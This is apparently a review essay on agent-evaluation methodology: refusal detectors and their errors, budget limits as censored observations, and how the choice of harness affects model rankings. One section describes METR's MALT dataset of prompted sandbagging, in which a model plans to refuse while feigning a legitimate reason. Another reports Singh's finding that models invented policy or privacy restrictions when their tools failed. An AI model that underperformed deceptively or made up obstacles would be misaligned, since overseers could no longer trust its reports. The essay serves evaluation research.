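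The sixth step is validation. One of the researchers labelled 400 samples by hand, and the team compared the scanner's labels with these. The scanner's F1 score was 0.998 for detecting whether the agent refused at all. Its accuracy across all four labels was 99.0%, or four mistakes.

F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2T / (2T + W + M)

where T is the number of refusals that the scanner correctly flagged, W the number of attempts it wrongly flagged and M the number of refusals it missed. Dubois and colleagues don't report precision and recall separately, but the formula narrows them down. If they calculated F1 in this way over all 400 samples, only one mistake and at least 200 correctly flagged refusals can produce 0.998. Precision and recall would then both be at least 99.5%, and at least half of the samples would be refusals.

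That is an excellent result, but it isn't clear which model was tested, because the paper names GPT-5 as the scanner model and then attributes the scores to Claude Sonnet 4. The paper also relies on one person's labels, on the grounds that refusals are relatively objective.

While reviewing the results, the researchers noticed that some models gave up on a task and claimed that it was unsolvable or that the environment was faulty. They then widened the definition of "indirect refusal" to include agents that abandon a task as unsolvable. They reran the scanner and compared it with the validation set but published no new scores, so the 0.998 applies to the old definition.

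The last step is to use the results, for example to count refusals by model or rerun the affected attempts. The researchers also released a ready-made refusal scanner, but its three labels (none, partial and complete) don't include a separate category for indirect refusals.

### Where people disagree about refusals

The wider definition would raise any success rate that excludes refusals, because some agents that call a task unsolvable are just stuck. Other researchers define refusals differently. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), which compared a panel of automatic judges with human labels, does not treat a response as a refusal if it says the request is impossible. *TACT-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents with tools handle users who push them to break the rules, counts only explicit refusals. It excludes confusion, failed execution, silent non-compliance and simply transferring the user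 to a human.

*TACT-Bench* also measured the accuracy of its detector, GPT-4.1, on agent transcripts. Two people read 100 conversations without seeing GPT-4.1's labels, and on average agreed with it on 95%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.897. But the task was fairly easy, because GPT-4.1 was given only attempts in which the agent had taken no forbidden action and had left the database in the correct state. It never had to separate refusals from botched or harmful work. The agreement figure also doesn't show whether GPT-4.1's mistakes were missed refusals or false alarms.

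Results on single responses are similar. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a language model correctly classified 95 of 100 responses. The panel in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* matched the majority of three human annotators on 45 of 50 responses. All five mismatches were false positives, and the annotators had split two to one on each.

People also sometimes disagree about whether a response is a refusal. Pairs of annotators in that study agreed on 82% to 90% of the responses, and in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) they agreed on 89.7% to 95.3%. WildGuard, a trained classifier, agreed with individual annotators about as often as they agreed with each other, while phrase matching did consistently worse. Part of a good detector's error rate therefore comes from unclear cases, and a more precise definition of refusal might help more than a better model.

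A detector's accuracy on one model also may not carry over to another. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two judges on the responses of eight models. The judges agreed closely on seven, but on the eighth, Ministral-3-8B, their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.396. The other models refused nearly everything, so their responses were easy to classify. Ministral refused less consistently, and many of its responses were borderline. Detector errors are probably most common on models that, like Ministral, refuse some tasks and attempt others.

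The study also sorted refusals of AgentHarm's prompts by their stated reason, including harm and missing tools. The study's judge for ordinary conversations counted both as refusals, because its instructions didn't require it to separate them. Evaluators should separate them when scoring capability, because a missing tool may be the evaluator's mistake.

The third invented transcript raises a similar problem, since the model's words suggest a refusal but the tool has failed. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) gave four older models from OpenAI and Meta 30 routine office requests and replaced the tools' results with empty or malformed data. With a neutral system prompt, the models made up a policy or privacy restriction in 1 of 396 valid attempts. When the prompt told them to prioritise privacy and data security, they made up a restriction in 15 of 380, and 9 of those 15 involved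 medical records.

A detector that checks only the model's words would probably count most of these as refusals. Singh therefore checks both what the model wrote and whether the tool returned usable data. The phrase list still missed the one case under the neutral prompt, where the model wrote that it was "not able to execute this task". Singh also had a language model classify the responses, and a person who labelled them without seeing its answers agreed with 15 of the 16 cases it had found.

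Evaluators can reduce this problem by giving the scanner access to tool outputs. AISI's scanner for the capture-the-flag transcripts processed the agents' comments one message at a time, without access to tool calls or hidden reasoning. AISI accepted the scanner's labels as accurate without validating them, and acknowledges that it would have been better to validate them.

### How detector errors change a score

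Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 50 succeed, 20 are refusals and 30 are ordinary failures. Its true success rate excluding refusals is 50/80, or 62.5%. If a detector misses M refusals and wrongly flags W ordinary failures, the reported rate is

S / (N − R + M − W)

The two kinds of error push the score in opposite directions:

| Detector | Refusals counted | Success rate excluding refusals |
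|---|---|---|
| No errors | 20 | 50/80 = 62.5% |
| Misses 5 and wrongly flags 5 | 20 | 50/80 = 62.5% |
| Misses 5 | 15 | 50/85 = 58.8% |
| Wrongly flags 5 | 25 | 50/75 = 66.7% |

The second detector produces the right score by luck, although a quarter of the attempts it flags are not refusals. An evaluator who reruns the flagged attempts will rerun five ordinary failures and miss five refusals.

Luck with one model also doesn't carry over to others. This detector misses a quarter of refusals and wrongly flags a sixth of ordinary failures. If another model has 50 successes and 50 ordinary failures, the detector will flag about 8 of the failures as refusals, and excluding them will raise the reported success rate from 50% to 54.5%. If a third model has 50 successes, 40 refusals and 10 ordinary failures, its reported rate will be about 73% instead of 83.3%. The reported gap between these two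 models will then be about 19 percentage points instead of 33.

Detectors can even create a gap between models that perform identically. Suppose two models have the same results as in the first example, but one always refuses with a stock apology and the other varies its wording. If a phrase list catches all 20 of the first model's refusals and 15 of the second's, their success rates excluding detected refusals will be 62.5% and 58.8%. With the precision and recall that Quan and colleagues measured for keyword detection, the reported rate would be about 57%. The detector doesn't affect the raw success rate, which is 50% in all of these examples because every model succeeds in 50 of its 100 attempts.

 

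### Deliberate underperformance

None of the three methods is designed to catch a model that pretends to try. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) contains 10,919 agent transcripts for testing whether monitors can detect cheating and deliberate underperformance. METR prompted Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce the examples of underperformance. In one, the model's reasoning includes a plan to refuse while seeming to have a legitimate reason it can't finish.

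The best monitors, which could read the model's reasoning where it was available, caught roughly 80% to 90% of bad behaviour while wrongly flagging 5% of harmless runs. But the prompted examples of bad behaviour were often obvious, and METR expects that some underperformance leaves no trace in a transcript. A refusal count therefore can't rule out underperformance.

### Validation on every model compared

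It is not yet clear whether harnesses can count refusals reliably enough to compare models. To find out, researchers would need to publish their detectors, test them on labelled transcripts from every model being compared, and report missed refusals and false alarms separately for each model. Dubois and colleagues and *TACT-Bench* both drew their samples from several models but give pooled figures, which could hide a detector's poor performance on one of them.

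MALT shows that a shared set of labelled agent transcripts is feasible. People reviewed 2,690 of its transcripts, and METR made 7,179 of the full set public. A similar set for refusals could borrow the review form from *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents with tools. The form has separate fields for whether the agent refused, whether the refusal was justified and whether something technical failed. Reviewers can also mark an attempt as indeterminate if it was too incomplete to judge, an option that would suit some refusals recorded as limit stops.

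The labelled sample has to include attempts that the detector didn't flag, or nobody will find the refusals it missed. It also has to be fairly large. The panel in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* was right on 45 of 50 responses, but the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from 78.6% to 95.7%. With 50 transcripts per model, an evaluator could easily misjudge whether a difference in the detector's accuracy between models is real or due to chance.

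Evaluators can then use the detector's error rate to estimate how much its errors could change the final score. Quan and colleagues did this by simulation for their measure of how often models produce potentially toxic protein sequences, and found that errors by their refusal judge changed it by at most 1.5 percentage points. If evaluators published the same calculation for a success rate that excludes refusals, readers could see which gaps between models are too small to trust.

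## How step, token, time and cost limits change failure counts

Many of the runs that a refusal detector has to classify ended because the harness reached a cap on messages, tokens, time or cost. Almost every agent evaluation needs such a cap, since a stuck agent can keep calling tools indefinitely. But a run stopped by a cap normally scores zero, so in the results it looks the same as a wrong answer, even if the model was two commands away from completing the task. In *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, Bouke (2026) audited 102 agent-safety evaluations and found that 79 did not separate runs that exhausted their budget from other failures.

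### What each limit counts

Inspect offers six kinds of limit, which evaluators can combine:

| Limit | What it counts | When Inspect checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Every message in the conversation, including tool outputs | Before each call to the model and whenever the conversation changes |
| Turns | Calls to the model | After each turn |
| Tokens | All tokens, output tokens only, or a weighted mix | At each call to the model |
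| Clock time | All time, including waiting | Continuously |
| Working time | Clock time minus time spent waiting | Periodically, for example at a call to the model |
| Cost | Tokens multiplied by the prices the evaluator has entered | At each call to the model |

Inspect checks tokens and cost only at calls to the model, so one long reply can take an attempt past its limit. AISI warns that if the evaluator lets Inspect cut old messages from a conversation that has grown too long, the message count may never reach the message limit.

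Some limits do not end the attempt. AISI explains that when a helper agent that the main agent calls as a tool reaches its limit, the main agent receives a message saying so and carries on.

### Equal limits, unequal treatment

The same limit can allow models different amounts of work, depending on the unit it counts. Suppose the cap is 100 messages, and the system message and the task take up the first two. A model that makes one tool call per turn adds two messages per turn, so it gets 49 turns and 49 tool calls. A model that makes four calls at once adds five messages per turn, so it gets about 20 turns and about 80 tool calls. If the cap were 50 turns instead, the first model would get 50 tool calls and the second would get 200.

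Token limits vary even more in what they count. By default, Inspect counts all tokens, and each turn sends the whole conversation to the model again. Suppose that on every turn the model writes 500 tokens and the tool returns 1,500. After 100 turns, the conversation is about 200,000 tokens long, but the running total is about 10 million. If the limit covers only output tokens, the total for the same attempt is 50,000.

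*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tests whether agents can turn their abilities into cheap, scalable artifacts. It uses a third method, counting output tokens double and cached input tokens (text the provider has recently processed) at one-tenth, to reflect what each type costs. Counted this way, the 100-turn attempt would use about 1.3 million of the paper's 5-million-token budget.

This makes published budgets hard to compare. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) wanted to compare their token budgets with the usual ones, but other evaluators had stated their limits in output tokens, turns or clock time. For two coding benchmarks, they had to estimate the equivalent from their own transcripts by checking how many tokens the models had used when the published limit would have stopped them.

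Clock time depends on the provider as well as the model. If a provider is slow, or rejects requests because too many arrive at once, the harness has to wait while the clock runs. An evaluator who runs more attempts in parallel may therefore see more of them time out. Inspect's working-time limit excludes most waiting, but with some providers, including Azure AI and Amazon SageMaker, Inspect can't separate a successful request from retries inside the software that sends it, so it counts time spent on retries as working time.

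The number of steps a cost limit allows depends on the model's prices. In most of their Cybench runs, Kassianik and colleagues capped each attempt at $2.10. Dividing each run's cost by its number of tool calls gives a rough price per call of about 3.4 cents for Claude Opus 4.8, 1.8 cents for GPT-5.5 and 0.3 cents for DeepSeek v4 Flash. At these rates, $0.80 buys about 24 tool calls from Opus 4.8, 45 from GPT-5.5 and 280 from DeepSeek v4 Flash. An equal cost cap is fair from the point of view of a customer with a fixed budget. But under an equal cap on tool calls, Opus 4.8 could cost about 12 times as much as DeepSeek v4 Flash, so no single cap is equal in both money and steps.

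### How a refusal becomes a limit stop

Suppose an evaluator runs Inspect's ReAct agent with its default settings and a 30-message cap, and the model declines the task in words every time.

1. The conversation starts with two messages, the system message and the task.
2. The model declines without calling a tool, which makes three messages.
3. Inspect adds its stock message asking the model to proceed or to call submit(), which makes four.
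4. The model declines again and Inspect repeats its message, so each round adds two more.
5. After 14 refusals, the conversation has 30 messages. Inspect checks the count before the next call to the model and ends the attempt.
6. The scorer finds no answer and gives a zero. The log gives the message limit as the reason for stopping.

The limit determines how many times the model declines before the attempt ends. This table assumes that the conversation starts at 1,000 tokens and that each refusal and stock message together add 50, of which the refusal is 15:

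| Limit | Refusals before the attempt ends |
|---|---|
| 30 messages | 14 |
| 50 turns | 50 |
| 500,000 tokens in total | about 120 |
| 250 messages | 124 |

The number of refusals in a transcript is therefore mostly a measure of the cap. An evaluator should count refused attempts, not refusal messages.

Evaluators can replace the default message with their own function that ends the loop at the first refusal, as Kassianik and colleagues did. This keeps a refused run from continuing until it reaches a limit. It is also cheap, as Claude Fable 5's 117 refused attempts at Cybench cost $1.64 in total. But it cuts off any model that would have resumed work after one more message.

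A compromise is to stop after several refusals in a row. Suppose a model that has just refused has a 30% chance of starting work each time the harness asks it to proceed. Stopping at the first refusal loses every attempt that begins with one. Stopping at the third gives the model two more chances, and it starts work in 51% of those attempts. With the 30-message cap, it gets 13 more chances and starts work in 99%. But if the model never starts work after refusing, the extra turns are wasted. Before choosing a rule, evaluators could check a sample of transcripts to see how often each model starts work after refusing, and after how many refusals.

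McFadyen and colleagues use a similar rule for repeated submissions. A second model compares the agent's answers, and the harness ends the attempt when three or more in a row mean the same thing. In AISI's transcript study, a model called B4 submitted its refusals as flags, and this rule would probably have stopped it after a few submissions. The harness should record such stops separately, because a model that repeats the same wrong answer would also trigger the rule.

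### The Cybench and BOTS budget replay

Kassianik and colleagues also tested how much their scores depended on the budget. They added up the spending in each finished attempt, call by call, and counted the attempt as a failure if it had gone over $0.80. They call this a retrospective cap. It works because the agents didn't know their cost budget, so a lower cap wouldn't have changed what they did before reaching it.

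| | Cybench within $0.80 | Cybench with full budget | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 (10.3 to 29.1) |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 10.3 (4.3 to 17.1) |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 2.6 (0.0 to 6.0) |

(The Opus 4.8 figures are from a run in June. The run in the paper's main results scored 76.2%.)

The lower cap turns about a quarter of Opus 4.8's successes into failures, although the transcripts are the same. Price is probably part of the reason, since Opus 4.8 averaged $0.81 per attempt in the main run, compared with $0.42 for DeepSeek v4 Flash and $0.36 for GPT-5.5. The three models rank in the same order at both budgets, but DeepSeek's lead over Opus 4.8 shrinks from 20.5 points to 11.9.

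A replay can only lower the budget, so it can't show what a model would have done with more. Because the researchers capped DeepSeek v4 Pro's attempts on Cybench at $0.75, the apparent lack of gain above $0.80 doesn't mean a larger budget wouldn't help.

On BOTS, the defensive benchmark, the larger budget raised GPT-5.5's score by 6.9 points and Opus 4.8's by 2.6, but didn't improve DeepSeek v4 Flash's. Opus 4.8 needed the larger budget for offence but hardly used it for defence, so a cost cap can restrict a model on one benchmark and have little effect on it on another.

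The BOTS runs also had a limit of 250 messages. DeepSeek v4 Flash reached it in 8 of 93 attempts with a $2.10 cap and in 14 of 93 with a $4.20 cap. DeepSeek v4 Pro reached it in 5 of 93. Doubling the cap raised DeepSeek v4 Flash's score by only 0.9 points, with an interval from −4.9 to +6.9, and Kassianik and colleagues conclude that the extra budget did not meaningfully improve the score. But the message limit may have hidden some improvement, since it ended more attempts under the higher cap. The researchers acknowledge that the message limit may have lowered the scores of models that make many tool calls.

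If all 14 of those attempts had earned full points on questions of average value, the score would have been about 15 points higher. The true effect is probably much smaller. Kassianik and colleagues observe that extra calls on BOTS often come after the agent has already missed the key evidence. DeepSeek v4 Flash also earned no points in attempts that cost more than $0.80, so there is little sign that its long attempts were about to succeed.

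### Completing a task without reporting it

An agent can also complete the task and then run out of steps before reporting it. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, testing 20 models as agents that move around simulated houses and carry out tasks such as turning on a lamp. The agent sees only what is in front of it and gets no signal when it succeeds. It has 5 to 40 steps, depending on the task, and must end by reporting whether it has finished or, in some tasks, the state of an object.

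The researchers give each model two scores. One is the share of episodes in which the house ends up in the right state. The other also requires a correct report, so an agent that runs out of steps before reporting gets no credit. Two models completed almost the same share of tasks but had very different scores when the report counted:

| | Task completed | Task completed and correctly reported |
|---|---|---|
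| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% |

InternVL3.5-38B completed the task in 399 of 1,000 episodes but lost credit for 225 of them. In 201 of those 225, it ran out of steps without reporting.

A higher limit probably wouldn't have helped much. When models reported correctly, they did so one to two steps after reaching the goal on average, whereas InternVL3.5-38B mostly kept navigating around the house. So these runs hit the limit because the model didn't recognise that the task was done. Whether they should count as failures depends on the task. A user who wanted the lamp on has what they asked for, but an agent that finds the flag in a capture-the-flag task and never submits it has given the user nothing.

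*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) lets agents submit a final report after they reach the action limit. Its agents help simulated patients get care, for example by finding out which insurer will pay for a walker. Each run is limited to 150 actions, and the prompt shows how many remain. At the limit, the harness blocks all further work but still lets the agent call the "finish" tool once to hand over the case. The grade is based on the state of the simulated world and the log of actions, so work completed before the limit still counts.

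The benchmark also reports why runs fell short, which a single failure rate would not show. In 1,053 of 1,974 runs, the agent didn't reach all the required outcomes. It stopped early by calling "finish" in 744 of these and reached the action limit in 219. Gemini 3.7 Flash didn't reach the limit in any of its 87 incomplete runs, but another model, Inkling, used all 150 actions in 54% of its runs. Vasudevan and colleagues expect that a higher limit might help models like Inkling but is unlikely to help those that stop early.

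### Limit stops as censored observations

Statisticians call an observation censored if it ends before the outcome is known. In a medical trial, a patient who is still alive at the end has survived at least that long, but nobody knows how much longer they will live. A run stopped by a limit is similar, because the model hadn't succeeded by then and nobody saw what it would have done next.

This suggests treating success as a curve. Let G(b) be the fraction of attempts that succeed with a budget of at most b. If the harness caps every attempt at c, and no other limit or error interferes, a single run shows G(b) for every budget up to c. For a larger budget, all we know is that

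G(c) ≤ G(b) ≤ G(c) + L/N

where L is the number of limit stops and N the number of attempts. The lower bound assumes that every limit stop would have ended in failure and the upper bound that every one would have ended in success. Both assume that a higher cap wouldn't change how the agent works.

The curves of two models can cross. Here are the results of two invented models, with 100 attempts each:

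| Budget per attempt | Solved by model A | Solved by model B |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 40 | 15 |
| $1 | 48 | 35 |
| $2 | 50 | 50 |
| $4 | 50 | 62 |

An evaluator would rank A first with a $1 cap per attempt and B first with a $4 cap. The scores at $1 aren't enough to show that the ranking might change, but the evaluator can see this by also counting the attempts that the cap stopped. If the $1 cap stopped 10 of A's attempts and 55 of B's, a higher cap could raise A's score to at most 58% and B's to at most 90%.

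Leaving limit stops out of the denominator, as some evaluators do with refusals, doesn't solve the problem. At $1, A would score 48/90, or 53%, and B would score 35/45, or 78%, well above the 62% B reaches at $4. B's score is higher at $1 because it would have failed most of the attempts that hit the cap anyway.

Real runs that stop at a limit are also concentrated on hard tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve a task with the time the task takes a skilled human. Tokens rise roughly in line with human time, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first.

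Kassianik and colleagues' replay shows no change in the models' ranking, at least between $0.80 and the full budget, but their results suggest that a limit on tool calls could change it. On Cybench, most models had found nearly all of their solutions within about 50 tool calls, while DeepSeek v4 Flash was still finding new ones after 800. A cap of 50 tool calls would lower DeepSeek v4 Flash's score, possibly below Opus 4.8's.

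### AISI's tests with larger token budgets

Some of the clearest evidence that limits affect scores comes from AISI's tests on cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent has to attack in many steps. According to OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, though OpenAI doesn't specify whether this is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so even the higher scores are lower bounds on what the agents can do.

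AISI later found similar effects on other tasks. One of its cyber ranges, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. About 8% of AISI's shorter cyber tasks were solved only with 10 million tokens or more, so an evaluator with a budget of 5 million would have recorded them all as failures.

The token budget also changes estimates of how fast AI is improving. AISI estimates a time horizon for each model, like METR's but at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. For the best models on its shorter cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. Newer models gain more than older ones, so the trend over the past year is about 60% steeper at the higher budget. AISI fits these horizons to "token-censored" success rates, which suggests that it doesn't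 treat a run stopped by the limit as an ordinary failure, but it hasn't published the full method yet.

Raising the token budget above its usual level improves performance on some benchmarks but not others. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, ran six models on five benchmarks with budgets of 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt, and used data from AISI's two cyber benchmarks. Performance kept rising well past the usual budgets on TerminalBench and on FrontierMath, a mathematics test. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model's performance levelled off within the usual budget.

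Some of the gains may also come from extra guesses. McFadyen and colleagues let agents submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in one condition told them whether each answer was right. The cyber data come only from runs with this feedback. Such feedback is realistic for a capture-the-flag task, where an attacker can often tell whether an exploit has worked, but less so for an academic exam question. The curves therefore show what a model can do with both more tokens and more submissions, and an evaluator who allows only one submission would probably see smaller gains.

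### Tight limits or loose limits

The main argument for tight limits is cost. Running all of BABA-Bench three times costs about $28 to $770 per model, even with its limit of 150 actions. Returns also tend to diminish as the budget grows. In the Cybench replay, DeepSeek v4 Flash solved about 30 of the 39 challenges on average within $0.80 per attempt, at $1.03 per solved challenge. With the full budget, it solved four more, at about $4.60 each. AISI describes choosing a budget as a trade-off between underestimating a model and paying for unproductive tokens.

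Tight limits can also be more realistic. Kassianik and colleagues point out that security teams have to work within a budget, so they need to know what a model achieves at a given cost. BABA-Bench uses its limit to keep agents from succeeding by brute force. OpenAI warns that too large a budget in tests of safeguards can overstate how likely or severe an attack is.

The argument for loose limits is that failing on a low budget is weak evidence that a model can't do the task. McFadyen and colleagues compare a restrictive budget to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. This matters most in safety assessments, because someone with more money than the evaluator could run the model past the point where the test stopped. It also matters when comparing old and new models, because a tight cap understates the newer models' abilities more.

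A loose cap can treat agents as equally as a tight one, so equal treatment isn't a reason to prefer a tight cap, though it is sometimes given as one. A tight cap also magnifies any unfairness in the choice of unit, such as steps or tokens, because it ends more attempts.

Success curves would settle most of this disagreement. A run with a loose limit also contains the result for every tighter limit in the same unit, so readers who care about cost and readers who care about maximum ability can use the same data. Evaluators would publish the curve for each model and separately report how many runs each kind of limit stopped. Inspect's logs already provide much of this information, since they record the number of turns in each attempt and, if the evaluator has set a token limit, the tokens used. The remaining objection to loose limits is the cost of the runs. AISI is working on ways to forecast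 high-budget results from cheaper runs, and on "minimum informative budgets", beyond which a model stops solving harder tasks.

Evaluators can't always get the curve from a single run. In BABA-Bench and *Agent in a Bottle*, agents can see how much of their budget remains and may pace themselves to fit it. If they do, a replay at half the budget would count some attempts as failures even though the agent would have finished them in time had it known about the lower limit. For these benchmarks, evaluators have to run the agent separately at each budget.

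McFadyen and colleagues warn that a curve may also appear to plateau because of a turn cap or a timeout instead of the model's own limits. For example, DeepSeek v4 Flash's score on BOTS looks flat between $2.10 and $4.20, and the only sign that money wasn't the sole constraint is that message-limit stops rose from 8 to 14.

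## Comparing models in one shared harness or in the harness that suits each

Like limits, the choice of harness can favour one model over another, because a model may do well with one harness's prompts and tools and badly with another's. Evaluators who compare models therefore have to choose between running them all in the same harness and running each in the harness where it performs best.

### The case for one shared harness

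Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, argue for a shared harness. If two models get different scores in different harnesses, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the models. They want evaluators to fix the harness and the task environment and change only the model, while each benchmark keeps its own tasks and tools.

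In their examples, harnesses differ widely in their prompts. The prompt in BFCL, a benchmark of tool use, has about 200 words and only specifies the output format, while the one in smolagents, an open-source harness, has about 2,000 words, with worked examples and a procedure for planning and replanning. Harnesses also differ in how strictly they parse tool calls that a model writes as plain text. If the model adds a stray comma, a strict harness records a failed call, while a lenient one repairs the call and continues. When a conversation outgrows the context window, some harnesses drop the oldest messages and others summarise them, so a model can fail a long task because the harness discarded information the model needed.

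The researchers compare a shared harness to a wind tunnel, which lets engineers compare two wings under the same conditions even though it doesn't reproduce real flight. They don't want to standardise coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They also reject these agents as the shared harness, because each company tunes its agent for its own models. A competitor's score in one of them would mostly measure how well its model works in a setup built for another model. The researchers recommend smolagents instead, with a versioned specification, and advise against directly comparing scores from different versions.

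The proposal also calls for a shared list of failure types, because existing benchmarks use categories that don't correspond to one another. This part matters most for refusals and stopped runs, since two evaluators using the same harness can still label the same ending differently.

### The case for each model's strongest setup

To measure the best a model can do, an evaluator needs a harness with the features the model relies on. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5, for example, did better on the company's cyber ranges when the harness used compaction, which condenses a long conversation while keeping what matters for the task. A harness without compaction would have understated the model's ability, and OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators describes avoidable understatement of this kind as "a measurement failure".

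But OpenAI doesn't recommend the strongest setup for every evaluation. It ties the choice of harness to the claim that the evaluator wants to support:

| Claim | Recommended harness |
|---|---|
| Capability: the model can do a certain kind of task | The strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget that a capable user would have |
| Comparison: one model outperforms another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with either one shared harness or a fixed set chosen in advance |
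| Safeguards: the protections are good enough | A setup that matches the strongest credible attack by the relevant kind of adversary |

So the two sides mostly agree about comparisons between models, but they differ on which harness the models should share. For coding agents, OpenAI suggests an open-source harness such as Codex CLI, the command-line version of its own product. Zhu, Sun and colleagues warn against this kind of choice. OpenAI also asks evaluators to run at least a baseline in Codex when they measure the capabilities of its models.

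OpenAI has a stake in the choice of harness because outsiders use these tests to judge its models. A harness that suits its models would help them on a leaderboard. But in a safety assessment, a higher capability score can lead to stricter precautions, so the advice to draw out a model's best performance isn't simply self-serving.

### CORE-Bench and ARC-AGI-3

The results on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the computations in published papers, are good evidence for the second position. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) used two harnesses on this benchmark: CORE-Agent, which was written for it, and a generalist agent based on smolagents and meant for many benchmarks. CORE-Agent did better in 9 of 12 comparisons, so the specialised harness looked like the better choice.

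Then Nicholas Carlini submitted a harness that used Claude Code. Two pages of the leaderboard, *Claude Code* and *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, give these results for Claude Opus 4.5:

| Harness | Score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 77.78% | $87.16 |
| CORE-Agent | 42.22% | $168.99 |
| Generalist agent | 33.33% | $127.41 |

Opus 4.5 at first seemed to fail more than half of CORE-Bench. A week later, after checking Carlini's results and correcting a few grading errors, Sayash Kapoor (2025) announced in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that the leaderboard's team considered the benchmark solved.

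The older Claude Opus 4.1 also scored 42.22% in Claude Code. Switching from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 in that harness therefore added 35.6 points, the same gain as switching Opus 4.5 from CORE-Agent to Claude Code.

GPT-6 Astra has a similar gap between its scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive environments. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported a score of 62.7% in the standard harness it uses for every provider, and 99.9% in a harness that uses OpenAI's context-management features. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. In OpenAI's terms, that score supports a comparison, while the 99.9% score supports a claim about capability.

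However, a provider's own harness doesn't always help. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither product seemed to outperform METR's default harnesses when measuring the time horizons of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. One of those defaults is a plain ReAct loop, and the other adds a second agent that gives advice before each action. Opus 4.5's large gain on CORE-Bench may therefore be due more to how badly CORE-Agent suited it than to any general advantage of Claude Code.

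### Interaction between model and harness

If a harness raised or lowered every model's score by the same amount, any shared harness would produce the same ranking. The trouble comes from interaction, which means that the effect of the harness depends on the model. Here are the scores of two invented models in two invented harnesses:

| | Harness X | Harness Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 50% | 55% |
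| Model B | 48% | 66% | 57% |
| Average | 54% | 58% | 56% |

Model A leads by 12 points in harness X, and model B leads by 16 in harness Y. Both comparisons are controlled and correct for their harness. B leads by 2 points on the average of the two harnesses and by 6 on each model's best score, but neither figure helps a user of harness X choose a model.

The size of the interaction in each cell is

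interaction = score − model's average − harness's average + overall average

For model A in harness X, this is 60 − 55 − 54 + 56 = +7 points. The other three cells are also 7 points above or below what the averages predict. On average, the models differ by only 2 points and the harnesses by 4, so the pairing of model and harness matters more here than either one alone.

A shared harness is useful for ranking models as long as another good harness would rank them in the same order. Running every model in the same harness makes the comparison fair in one sense, but it doesn't guarantee that the ranking would hold in another harness.

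If an evaluator runs each combination of model and harness only once, an interaction between the two is hard to distinguish from chance. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, therefore splits the variation in scores into parts due to the model, the harness, their interaction and differences between repeated runs.

### Two studies that cross models with harnesses

Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, ran every model in every harness, apart from models that couldn't process the images in some tasks. Both studies matched the external conditions but let each harness work in its own way:

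| | *Harness-Bench* | *When Agents Fail* |
|---|---|---|
| Models and harnesses | 10 models, 7 harnesses | 4 models, 4 harnesses |
| Tasks | 300 simulated work tasks | Six existing benchmarks |
| Attempts per combination and task | 1 | 4 |
| Total attempts | 20,454 | 52,168, including some extra tests |
| Matched | Task files, scorer, a cap of 150 turns | Tasks, scorer, tool permissions, budgets, termination conditions |
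| Left to the harness | Prompts, tools, context management, recovery | Prompts, interfaces, context management, recovery, its own stopping rules |

Even when harnesses run under the same external termination conditions, one may retry a failed call or ask the model to continue where another ends the attempt. Such differences are part of the harness effect in these studies.

In Harness-Bench, the choice of harness changed a model's average score on the 274 tasks without images by 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the ten models, and by 39.2 points for Qwen3.8-27B. Differences between models were often smaller. Averaged over all seven harnesses, the eight strongest models scored from 65.8 (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) to 70.7 (GPT-5.6 Sol).

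Some of the harness effect is noise, because the range is the gap between the best and worst of seven scores, and chance variation widens it. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the 7.4-point gap between Codex and Nanobot has a 95% interval of 4.1 to 10.8, so it is clearly real, but a gap of 2 or 3 points between two harnesses might not be.

GPT-5.6 Sol came first in six of the seven harnesses, but the order of the models below it depended on the harness. Kimi-K3, for example, was third of ten in OpenCode and ninth in Claude Code. No harness was best for every model, and six of the seven were best for at least one.

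The results also weaken the assumption that models perform best in their own company's harness. On the tasks without images, Codex ranked sixth of seven for GPT-5.6 Sol, sixth for GPT-5.6 Terra and fifth for GPT-5.6 Luna. It did better on the tasks with images, where it ranked first for Sol and Terra, but there were only 26 of those tasks.

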